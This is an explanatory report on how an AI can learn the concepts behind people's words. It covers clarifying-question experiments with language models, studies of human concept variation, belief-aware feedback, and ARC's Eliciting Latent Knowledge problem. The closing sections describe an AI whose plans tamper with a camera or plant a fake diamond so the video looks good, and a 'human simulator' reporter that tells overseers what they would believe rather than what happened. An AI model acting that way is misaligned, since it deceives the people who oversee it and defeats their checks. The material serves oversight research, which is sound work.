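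The error rate may also differ from question to question. If people are so unfamiliar with industrial grit that they get it wrong 40 per cent of the time, asking about it yields only 0.03 bits, and the cut gem becomes a much better choice. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with twenty questions, a game in which one player guesses what the other is thinking of. The guesser knows that the answer is a man born in the twentieth century. "Is this person European?" has an uncertain answer (0.97 bits), but the answer would be fairly clear if the guesser knew who the man was (0.17 bits), so the gain is 0.80 bits. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" also has an uncertain answer (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain if the guesser knew who the man was (0.88 bits), so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

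Choosing the most informative question at each step doesn't always lead to the fewest questions overall. For example, suppose a stone counted as a diamond under A alone. No such stone can exist here, because anything A covers is carbon and D covers it too, but asking about one would yield 0.97 bits, slightly less than asking about the grit. The AI would still have a 40 per cent chance of finishing after that question, and if another stone could then pick out B, it would need only 1.9 questions on average. For cases where better sequences do exist, Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that train a program to choose questions for the total information the series will yield.

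### Language models that choose their own questions

In the diamond example, someone supplied the candidates, their probabilities and the stones. Recent systems get the equivalents from a language model. Most of these systems try to find out what a user wants, and their candidates are written out by the model, as programs or names for example. Few experiments have asked people about concepts inside a network, as DivDis and the CoinRun agent were designed to do. The formula also works for these internal concepts, because it needs only the answer each candidate predicts.

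Much of the later work starts from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 interview people about which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up cases for the person to judge. It was told only to ask something informative and easy to answer, and it did not calculate information gain. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

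Some of the study's 388 participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted instead of talking to GPT-4, and others labeled existing articles. The interviews usually led to better predictions than the paragraphs, and people found them no more demanding. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, though the study was too small to establish this for the bread. For article recommendations, interviews also clearly beat labeling, whether the articles were picked at random or drawn in turn from 15 groups of similar articles.

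For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The result could be noise, but it suggests that people can judge a case correctly even when they can't state the rule.

Kobalczyk and colleagues added a calculation for choosing each question. At each step, their program samples possible solutions from a language model and checks that they fit everything the user has said. It also samples a few questions, works out what the answer to each would be if each solution were correct, and asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. They tested this on a version of twenty questions with 15 animals and ten questions per game. The program considered 20 possible animals and five questions at a time.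 The model then listed its ten best guesses, and the score was 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if it wasn't on the list.

With GPT-3.5, the average score was 6.2, compared with 4.9 when the model chose the questions directly. A third version, which weighted the animals by the model's own probabilities, scored only 4.1. Those probabilities were a poor guide to which animals people had in mind, and treating all the animals as equally likely worked better. This casts some doubt on figures like the 0.4 for candidate A. They don't affect the choice in the diamond example, because with equal probabilities, asking about the grit still yields 1.00 bit and every other question yields 0.81.

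The second test used programming problems with incomplete instructions. In one, the task is to write a function that removes from a list all elements that occur more than once, but it is unclear whether to keep one copy of each. The AI could propose an example of correct behaviour for the user to confirm or reject, or supply an input and ask for the correct output. The researchers got the answers by running a correct program, so the simulated user never made mistakes.

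On a set of competition problems, about 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's code solutions were correct before any questions. After four yes-or-no questions, this rose to 63 per cent if the model chose the questions itself and 75 per cent if the program chose the ones with the highest information gain. With open questions, the figures were 75 and 87 per cent. On an easier set of problems, choosing questions by information gain added less than two percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but about ten or more for the weaker GPT-3.5.

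Worked examples help a model write correct programs even when the instructions are clear, so some of the improvement has nothing to do with ambiguity. The method also takes a lot of computation. In the animal game, each question takes about 125 calls to the language model, mostly to answer five questions about 20 animals. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider this computation less valuable than a person's time.

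Their program assumes that every candidate predicts a definite answer, so it leaves out the second term of the formula. Choudhury and colleagues put it back. Their system, BED-LLM, asks the language model how likely each answer would be if a given candidate were right, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains. They tested it on the full twenty-question game with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things, and a second copy of the model answered the questions. The success rates with GPT-4o were as follows:

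| How the program chose questions | Animals (%) | Celebrities (%) | Things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asked whatever it thought best | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Most even split of the candidates | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Most uncertain answer (first term only) | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| Both terms (BED-LLM) | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| Both terms, without checking candidates against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |

The second term made the most difference for celebrities. Many questions about a famous person have debatable answers, while a question like whether an animal has feathers has a clear one. Language models often suggest candidates that contradict earlier answers. The last row of the table shows that when the program didn't remove these candidates, careful selection did worse for animals and things than no selection at all.

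Choudhury and colleagues also had the system learn about the film tastes of 200 imaginary users by asking each of them five multiple-choice questions. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model that chose its questions freely. Choosing the question with the most uncertain answer brought no improvement. That rule could select a question about a user's favourite ice cream, because the answer is hard to predict, even though it has nothing to do with films.

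Language models played the users in nearly all of these tests. Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could stand in for their participants when given a description of an imaginary person. It imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on moral questions. We should therefore be careful about applying results from tests about animals and films to words like "person" or "safe".

### A robot that questions its teammate

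*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a robot that asks questions about a human's world model. In its example, a worker who is used to one robot gets a new one, which can topple over when it turns unless it has lowered its torso and tucked in its arm. The robot asks questions to find out whether the worker knows about these two conditions. The worker may know about both, either or neither, so there are four possible models of what the worker believes. With n uncertain conditions, there are 2ⁿ possible models.

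The robot asks how to get from room A to room B. If the worker just says "move", they know about neither condition. If they say "crouch, then move", they know about the torso. In principle, one answer can distinguish all four models, and the worker doesn't need to know how the robot represents conditions. But as Grover and colleagues define the actions, tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so a worker who wanted the shortest plan would say "tuck, then move" whether they knew about both conditions or only the arm.

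The method avoids such confusion by isolating one condition at a time. The robot says that its torso is already lowered and then asks how to get to room B. The answers "move" and "tuck, then move" can then differ only because of the arm. If a worker's plan might still be hard to interpret, the robot proposes its own plan and asks whether it would work.

Each question of this kind halves the number of models. On a standard planning problem about a rover, ten uncertain conditions gave 1,024 possible models, and the program needed 9.4 questions on average. Yes-or-no questions alone would have taken ten, but the program could sometimes ask about two conditions at once. About half of its questions proposed a plan for the worker to check. A simulated teammate, not a person, gave the answers. The method assumes that the worker always finds the shortest plan and that the true model is on the list.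 If the worker believed in an unlisted condition, the robot might attribute a "no" to the wrong condition.

### Sharpening one concept or noticing another

An AI can ask excellent questions about the boundary of the wrong concept, as the tank classifier in Arbital's example does when it asks about random pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100, and the training pictures with tanks were all below 30 while those without were all above 70. The boundary could be anywhere in between. If the AI considers only brightness, asking about a field of random pixels at brightness 50 has an expected information gain of 1 bit. The person says there is no tank, so the AI asks about brightness 40, gets another "no", and gains another bit.

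The calculation is correct each time, but it covers only the uncertainty among the candidates the AI has considered. Rainforth and colleagues note that this sometimes leaves a program stuck asking similar questions. Their extreme example is a program that assumes a straight-line relationship between two quantities. It always calculates that measurements at the two ends of the range will be the most informative, so it never measures the middle, where the data might show that the relationship is curved.

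Adding the right concept to the list may not be enough. Suppose the AI gives "contains a tank" a probability of 0.1 and "is dark" a probability of 0.9. It will ask about the random pixels, because they still have an expected gain of 0.99 bits, while a photograph of a tank in sunshine has only 0.47. But almost all of those 0.99 bits are about where the brightness boundary lies. If the AI counts only information about which of the two concepts is right, the expected gain is 0.09 bits for the pixels and 0.47 for the sunny tank. In Rainforth and colleagues' framework, the designer can choose what the program tries to learn and treat everything else as a "nuisance parameter", which the program needs for making predictions but doesn't try to find out.

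Even the pixel questions will eventually reveal the mistake, but only if "contains a tank" is on the list. A "no" has a 50% chance under the brightness concept and is certain under the tank concept, so each "no" doubles the odds in favour of the tank concept. Those odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 16 to 9 after four such answers.

Arbital suggests several ways to add a second concept to the list. One is to look for something the positive examples share that the learned concept leaves out. Another is to generate random instances of the learned concept and see whether a program can tell them from the real examples. A program could easily tell dark fields of pixels from photographs of tanks, which would show that the network had missed something. A third is to block the learned concept and train again to see what else fits, much as D-BAT trains a second model to disagree with the first.

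The methods in this report differ in what their questions can find:

| Method | What it compares | Edge of one concept, or a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about cases near a learned boundary | Positions of the boundary | Edge |
| Choosing labels by information gain about a network's settings | Versions of the network that fit the labels | Usually edge; a rival if some version has learned it |
| DivDis, D-BAT and ACE | Classifiers trained to disagree | Rival |
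| Grover and colleagues | Combinations of listed conditions | Rival, if somebody listed it |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues; Choudhury and colleagues | Solutions a language model writes | Rival, if the model thinks of it |
| Li and colleagues | No explicit list | Rival, if a question happens to bring it up |

Open questions have an advantage because the user can give an answer that matches none of the candidates. If the user says the search function should return −1 when the item is missing, the AI immediately learns that all four programs are wrong. A yes-or-no question about one of the four outputs would have ruled out only that output.

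### Whether models ask at all

A language model that knows how to choose a good question may still not ask one. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, on about 1,300 mathematics problems from which either a necessary fact or the question itself had been removed. In one example, the model has to work out how many tiles a living room floor needs, given the size of the tiles and the length of the room but not its width. The models asked for the missing information about 25 per cent of the time, and about 50 per cent of the time when the instructions said they could. They rarely asked about complete problems. When DeepSeek R1 didn't ask for a missing fact, it reasoned for up to twice as long as it did on complete problems.

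The models may detect ambiguity more often than these figures suggest. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked whether it is ambiguous, but seldom respond to one with a clarifying question. Giving them retrieved documents makes them ask for clarification even less, whether or not the question is ambiguous. An AI with a lot of background information about diamonds might similarly be less likely to check what "diamond" means.

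Even a model that asks for the right thing may not be able to use the answer. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) presents 2,310 mathematics problems that each lack exactly one fact. A second model is given the fact and reveals it only if the request identifies it. "What is the missing value of a(1)?" works, but a general request for help doesn't. Some models never obtained the fact, and others obtained it but miscalculated. The paper therefore scores asking and solving separately. That would also make sense for an AI that asks about concepts, because it might ask a perfect separating question and then update its probabilities incorrectly.

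More recent models still rarely ask about everyday requests. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on vaguer versions of real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, they first removed the goal from "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", so that it began "Work on this article", and then removed the details as well. GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 1.6 per cent of the requests without a clear goal and 10.8 per cent of those that also lacked details. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 8.8 and 8.4 per cent, and the other five models never exceeded 4 per cent.

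Answering without asking a question first is sometimes reasonable. Anyone who receives an article and a request for five bullet points on its economic implications can guess that the user wants a summary. Answering "Help me work on this article" without asking anything is harder to defend.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to get one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask more. The table shows how often it asked:

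| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Goal unclear (%) | Goal and details missing (%) | Complete request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With instructions that encourage questions | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| With a program that chooses questions to reduce uncertainty | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 |
| After training on which questions to ask | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

Only training taught the model to distinguish vague requests from complete ones. Encouraging it to ask questions made it ask about complete requests almost as often as vague ones. The program in the third row, which Choudhury and colleagues class with the methods that look for an even split, had the same effect. Such a program can rank questions, but it may not detect when none is needed.

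During that training, the researchers rewarded the model both for the missing facts each question recovered immediately and for how well the conversation was likely to go afterwards. Without the second reward, the model recovered almost as many facts per question, but its final answers covered noticeably less of what the user wanted. This result shows the weakness of always choosing the most informative next question in a real system.

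The user in these tests was again a language model, with a fixed list of hidden facts, and it revealed one whenever a question matched it. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, since real people give partial answers, change the subject, or form a preference only when asked.

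## What a person's answer shows about their concept

The calculations so far have treated an answer as a report of what a word means to the person, apart from an occasional mistake. Real answers are harder to interpret. Suppose an AI shows someone a cut gem with a carbon lattice grown in a laboratory, asks whether it is a diamond, and hears "no". The AI's candidates are the same as before: A, a carbon lattice of any origin (0.4); B, a carbon lattice that formed underground (0.3); C, any clear, cut, sparkling stone (0.2); and D, any form of carbon (0.1). The "no" could report any of these:

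- A settled concept. The person has always meant stones from underground.
- A belief about the case. The person thinks laboratory stones are imitations made of something other than carbon.
- A judgment made on the spot. The person has never thought about where diamonds come from, and might have said "yes" if the question had mentioned chemistry first.
- A decision. The person wants people to keep the word for mined stones from now on, perhaps because sellers have misled buyers.

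Each calls for a different update:

| What the "no" reports | Probabilities of A, B, C and D afterwards | What the AI should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Settled concept | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Use B |
| Belief that the stone is an imitation | 0.5, 0.375, 0, 0.125 | Correct the belief and ask again |
| Judgment on the spot, as likely to be "no" under any candidate | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | Ask again later in different words |
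| Decision | Unchanged for earlier instructions; 0, 1, 0, 0 for later ones | Record when the new rule starts |

A person who thinks the stone is an imitation is in effect answering a question about zirconia. Only C counts zirconia as a diamond, so the answer eliminates C and leaves A more likely than B. An AI that mistook this belief about the stone for a settled concept would become certain of B, even if the person meant A.

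The AI can learn more from follow-up questions, such as what the person thinks the stone is made of or whether they would have called it a diamond last year. But people don't always know how settled their own concepts are, or how many other people share them.

### How far people differ and waver

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each of them one animal or politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. Reliability between people averaged only 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two random participants are as likely to disagree as agree. The 50 per cent figure can't be a simple rate of agreement, because reliability was as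 low as 33 per cent for some concepts, and people choosing between two options agree at least half the time on average.

Their main result doesn't depend on that figure. They grouped participants who gave similar answers, using a method that adds a group only when doing so explains the answers enough better to justify the extra complexity. The method allows for people sometimes changing their answers, so those changes shouldn't create extra groups. It produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the method produced 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

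Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their similarity judgments. They guessed about two-thirds whether actual agreement was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent, and guessed higher only when nearly everyone agreed. So when someone tells an AI that everybody uses a word their way, the AI should give that claim little weight.

However, people who disagree about what a finch resembles may still apply the word "finch" to the same birds. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have different concepts of "graceful" rather than of "seal". Their experiments show that people's concepts vary, but provide less evidence about which things each person's concept includes.

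Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), asked about boundaries directly, using Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The standard view among philosophers is that this liquid is not water. Participants read about the liquid, or about similar cases of gold and tigers, and could say that it was water, was not water, or was water in one sense but ultimately not in another. The table shows the choices of participants who passed two comprehension checks (391 of 600, including those who read about things with a different appearance).

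| Looks the same but has a different inner structure | In one sense yes, in another no (%) | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68 | 6 | 26 |
| Tiger | 42 | 21 | 37 |
| Water | 54 | 21 | 25 |

A yes-or-no question would have hidden the most popular answer in all three cases. Some people may have chosen that answer because it is easy to agree that almost anything is true in "a sense". Between 15 and 25 per cent chose it even for things that looked nothing like water, gold or tigers, but those percentages are well below the figures in the table.

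In another experiment, 456 people each read about one of the three cases and rated how far they agreed that the thing described was water, gold or a tiger. In the water version, some first read that a university science department had to provide students with water for practical tests. Others read that a town prohibited people from making home pools of water without approval. The gold and tiger versions had similar rules. People who read about the town agreed more than those who read about the science department, and people given no context fell in between. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern for genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people recruited online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale. The context accounted for roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in ratings.

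Each participant saw only one context, so these experiments can't show whether thinking about a laboratory would change someone's next answer about a swimming pool. An AI that asks each person several questions could check for such effects by varying the order of the questions from person to person.

Someone whose answer changes with the context may be judging on the spot, or may have two settled concepts and use each where it fits. Tobia and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, but concede that people might instead see the liquid as a borderline case, as they might see a man of 5 feet 11 inches as tall in a sense. An AI could test for two settled concepts by repeating the question within each context. Someone who has them should answer consistently within each context, whether the laboratory or the pool, while someone judging on the spot may waver in both.

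### Cases nobody foresaw

A person may also have no answer because the meaning of the word doesn't settle the question. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) discusses open texture, an idea that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann published in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be a case where neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. He thought that "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions".

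Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove the vagueness by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Nobody can remove open texture this way, because nobody knows in advance where doubt will arise. "Mother" seemed clear until technology let one woman produce the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it. An AI that searches its world model for cases that distinguish its candidate concepts may find such gaps before people do.

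According to Shapiro and Roberts, speakers can deal with a new case in three ways. They can decide whether the word applies, use it in two senses, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A yes-or-no question allows only the first. If the AI also lets people say that a case needs a new word, it can learn that neither of its candidate concepts should get the old word.

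*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly distinguishing semantic points, about what a word means, from epistemic points, about what people can know. If we couldn't tell whether the giant animal was a cat, the meaning of "cat" might not settle the case, or it might settle it in a way we hadn't worked out. An AI faces the same uncertainty when a person says "I don't know".

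### Discovering a concept or extending it

The main opposing view is that words such as "gold" and "water" refer to natural kinds, classes that exist whether or not anyone has described them. On this view, scientists discover the boundaries of these classes and correct ordinary speakers' mistakes. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this, but they point out that people also classify things for other purposes. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges.

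In Arbital's diamond maximizer example, once the AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. A carbon-14 atom forms the same chemical bonds as an ordinary carbon atom but is heavier because it has two extra neutrons. It is also radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. Chemists call it carbon, but whether the people who asked for diamonds would be happy with it depends on what they wanted the diamonds for.

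The chimpanzee case shows the value judgment more clearly. Suppose the AI has always applied "person" to whole human minds and now models minds as collections of parts. A chimpanzee has some of these parts, including the capacity for empathy and for planning towards a goal, but has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Arbital supposes that all these facts are known, so whether a chimpanzee is a person is largely a question of how much we should care about it. A programmer who redefined "person" as a brain with certain regions and abilities would be answering this moral question, even if they only meant to tidy up the code.

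On one view, a person who answers such a question is discovering their concept. They already cared about certain things, and thinking about the chimpanzee reveals whether language is one of them. If so, the answer is evidence about their concept and can be wrong, so the AI should ask again after the person has learned more. It can also use the result to interpret earlier instructions.

On the other view, the answer extends the concept. Nothing the person had thought or said determined whether chimpanzees were included, so the answer is more like a new rule than a measurement. Expected information gain is then misleading. It might be calculated as 1 bit about which concept the person had, when the AI could learn only what they would choose. The AI needs to know who is entitled to make that choice and whether they can change it later. It also shouldn't conclude that anyone who answered differently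 in the past was mistaken.

Each view seems right about some answers. Someone who calls a zirconia a diamond and takes it back after seeing a chemical analysis was trying to get something right. Someone who knows all the relevant facts about chimpanzees and still hesitates may have nothing left to find out about what they meant. As a rough test, an AI could supply the missing facts and see whether people's answers stop changing. Stable answers wouldn't prove that the concept was there all along, because people may stick to a decision once they have made it.

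### Working out what the person believed

The false belief about laboratory stones is the easiest of the four readings to handle mathematically. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that an AI should interpret a person's feedback in light of what the person believes has happened. They describe behaviour by its features, the higher-level properties that matter to the person. For a piece of behaviour x, let λᵢ(x) be how strongly feature i is really present, εᵢ(x) how strongly the person believes it is present, and rᵢ how much they value it. Then

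True value of x = Σ λᵢ(x) × rᵢ

Feedback on x = Σ εᵢ(x) × rᵢ

Lang and Forré call λ the person's ontology. The AI sees the feedback and tries to infer the true value. If it knows ε, it can work out r from the feedback and then apply r to what really happened. The same method would work for the meaning of "diamond" if the feedback were a score for how well the word fitted each stone.

In one of their examples, an AI wants to write stories for a child called Alice, who cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She scores four stories:

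| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits all four scores: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The AI can now score stories that Alice has never heard.

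Feedback doesn't always show what a person values. Suppose someone rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. If they never believe that a vulnerability is present, their ratings contain no information about how much they mind vulnerabilities. The ratings would be the same even if they liked them. Adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that they do notice solves the problem, even though they still miss the other one.

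Lang and Forré prove that feedback identifies the intended values if each possible behaviour's features are a weighted combination of the features people believed they saw in the examples. People must therefore sometimes notice each kind of problem, though they don't have to notice it every time.

Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. If the AI knows that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it doesn't need story 3. In another example, a robot hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. A person watching from below can't tell which row anything is in, so an AI that allows different rewards in different rows can't learn the right rewards from this person. If the AI knows that people don't care which way round the scene is, the 16 arrangements of hand and button reduce to three, and the person's feedback is enough to learn the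 rewards.

An AI usually won't have a list of the person's features. Lang and Forré show that it can use its own features instead if some linear translation, which only multiplies features by fixed numbers and adds them up, turns them into the person's. The same translation has to work for both what really happened and what the person believed. The AI doesn't need to know the translation. If it exists, and the AI's own version of the model leaves no ambiguity, the feedback leads to the right values.

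Linearity limits which concepts a translation can recover. The AI that stored "cloudy" and "tank or clouds but not both" could work out "tank" by checking whether the two differed, but no linear translation can do this. Lang and Forré cite evidence, including the success of sparse autoencoders, that large models represent many human concepts linearly.

Representing what people believe is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of their proposal. If the person can't see something, the AI can restrict itself to the same view. If the AI understands more from that view than the person does, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested any of this, and a model that imitates what people say may not represent the world internally as those people do.

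An AI with the wrong model of a person's beliefs can draw badly wrong conclusions from their answers. Suppose Alice misses the rule-breaking in story 1 and so scores it −1 instead of −3. If the AI assumes she noticed the rule-breaking, it will conclude that she doesn't mind it at all.

Smaller errors may do less harm. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) used an earlier model in which people assign probabilities to complete histories of what the AI did. They proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the correct beliefs would leave no ambiguity about those values. For example, if Alice saw rule-breaking at a strength of 1 and the AI assumes 0.9, it will infer a value of about −2.2 instead of −2.

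The errors must be smaller when the examples don't separate the features well. Suppose the only evidence about non-linear storytelling and moral lessons comes from two nearly identical stories, with strengths of (1, 1) and (1.1, 1). Alice's values of 2 and −1 give scores of 1 and 1.2. If the AI assumes (1.2, 1) for the second story, it will infer values of 1 and 0. An error of 0.1 in one strength has halved the first value and changed the second from −1 to 0. This is another reason to choose questions on which the candidates clearly differ.

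Lang and colleagues also ran four small simulations in which an AI installed software and a simulated person judged it from a log. Standard training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the person's beliefs into account found it in three of the four, though the researchers attribute one success to luck because the feedback was still ambiguous. The learner was given the person's actual beliefs, which no real system would have.

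### Pooling answers from many people

There may be no typical human evaluator to imitate. Marti and colleagues cite an observation from older psychology research that the "average person" in a study may not resemble any of its participants.

Combining answers works well when people share a concept and make independent mistakes. If each person is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority answer from five people will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if most people believe that laboratory stones are imitations, asking more people won't help.

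When people have different concepts, a majority vote can produce one that nobody has. Suppose ten people mean B, ten mean C and ten mean D, and they all answer correctly for their own concept:

| Is this a diamond? | B | C | D | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut lab-grown gem | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dull lab-grown grit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cut zirconia | No | Yes | No | No |
| Graphite | No | No | Yes | No |

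The majority's answers don't match any of the AI's four candidates. Suppose the AI starts with equal probabilities for the candidates and assumes that everyone shares one concept and answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. It will then give A, B and C the same probability, although nobody means A. That probability will be more than three billion times the probability it gives D, which a third of the people mean.

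The AI could avoid this by looking at each person's answers together. Ten people give exactly B's answers, ten give C's and ten give D's, which random mistakes would almost never produce. The AI can see these patterns only if the same people answer several questions, so asking 30 people all four questions is better than asking 120 people one each. Repeating some questions also helps, as in Marti and colleagues' experiment. If people match their own earlier answers much more often than they match each other's, they probably have different concepts or different beliefs about the cases, and the AI can ask about their beliefs separately.

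Grouping people may not be enough. *Centroid analysis* describes a study of 500 Reddit users in which word meanings differed between people and also within the same person's writing on different topics. The AI may therefore need to separate the same person's answers about jewellery from their answers about cutting tools.

Some people's answers may also deserve more weight. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses how speakers with different expertise can know different things about a word. If most people use "diamond" for whatever a competent gemmologist would call a diamond, the AI should ask a gemmologist instead of averaging everyone's guesses. This wouldn't work for "person", because a primatologist can say what chimpanzees can do but has no special authority over how much everyone else should care about them. If 55 per cent of people say that a chimpanzee is a person, someone still has to decide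 whether a bare majority is enough to settle the question.

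## Mappings that agree on every question a person can answer

Asking an expert doesn't help when the expert sees the same misleading evidence as everyone else. If a thief has swapped a diamond for a perfect copy and the AI can only show people a video of it, the copy will fool a gemmologist too. In such cases, a wrong mapping can predict people's answers better than the right one.

### A cat and a hacked camera

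In Christiano's example, an AI's world model contains two situations in which a camera shows a cat. In REAL′, a cat is in the room. In FAKE′, the room is empty and someone has hacked the camera. The human's world model also contains both situations, because people know what a hacked camera is. The intended mapping c sends REAL′ to "cat" and FAKE′ to "hacked camera".

Christiano's indirect mapping, c*, goes by way of the video. It takes a state s′ of the AI's world model, works out what the camera would record, and returns what a person would infer from the recording:

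c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

O′(s′) is the recording that the AI expects, and P gives the probability that a person who saw it would assign to each history s. The recording is the same in REAL′ and FAKE′, so c* maps both to the same answer, which is "cat" unless the person is suspicious. An AI that uses c* may know all about the hacking, and needs that knowledge to predict the recording, but its answer depends only on the recording.

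The table shows how each mapping answers the question "Is there a cat in the room?"

| Situation | What the person knows | Person's answer | Intended mapping | Indirect mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, working camera | Video of a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Empty room, working camera | Video of an empty room | No | No | No |
| Empty room, clumsy hack | Video of a cat that flickers | No | No | No |
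| Empty room, flawless hack | Video of a cat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empty room, flawless hack | Video of a cat, plus a visit to the room that the AI didn't allow for | No | No | Yes |

The indirect mapping matches the person's answers in the first four rows, and would match them on any other question about these videos. c* predicts what people conclude from what they see, so if their answers depend only on what they see, it predicts all of them. Only the last row is evidence against the indirect mapping, and that row requires a person who knows more than the AI assumed.

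The fourth row is harmful if the AI takes people's answers at face value. If it starts out 90 per cent sure of the intended mapping and assumes that 10 per cent of answers are wrong, one "yes" about a flawless fake lowers its confidence to 50 per cent, and a second lowers it to 10 per cent. An AI that allowed for people's false beliefs, as Lang and Forré propose, would avoid this mistake because it would expect a "yes" from anyone watching the fake, whichever mapping was right. But the question would then have an expected information gain of zero.

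### The direct translator and the human simulator

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published an analysis of this problem, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the system picks plans whose predicted videos look good. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some of them produce good-looking videos by tampering with the camera or leaving a fake diamond on the pedestal.

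The engineers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on cases that people fully understand and hope that it will also answer correctly in cases that people don't. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator uses the intended mapping. For example, a person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the diamond's position in that record and picks the description that fits. The human simulator uses the indirect mapping. It takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor and works out what a person who had seen both would believe.

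The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the training data can't favour the direct translator. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Why the wrong mapping may be easier to learn

Both mappings fit the data equally well, so the result depends on which one is easier to learn in training. Christiano argued that this could well be the indirect one. Both require the AI's own world model and an understanding of human questions. The intended mapping also requires learning c, which may be very complicated, while the indirect mapping requires learning the human's world model. That model may take little extra information to specify, because people presumably arrived at it by looking for a simple account of their observations, and it describes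 the same world as the AI's own model.

Christiano wrote that the argument "feels kind of shaky". The AI's world model and c together largely determine the human's model. An AI that had learned c might therefore have little left to learn about the human's model, and this saving could offset the complexity of c.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalising complexity during training. This could work while the predictor is small, because the human simulator needs the entire human model to answer even one kind of question. Suppose that model takes 10 million bits to describe, and a direct translator that only counts the people in a room takes 1 million. The penalty then favours the direct translator. As predictors improve, the human simulator stays the same size, but the direct translator may have to work through more layers between people and whatever the predictor represents, such as molecules,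 atoms and fields. If the direct translator grows to 100 million bits, the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concede that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world has a limited number of layers.

### Giving people better evidence

The last row of the table suggests that people should know things the AI doesn't expect them to know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider letting one person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer will give an answer that contradicts the operator's label.

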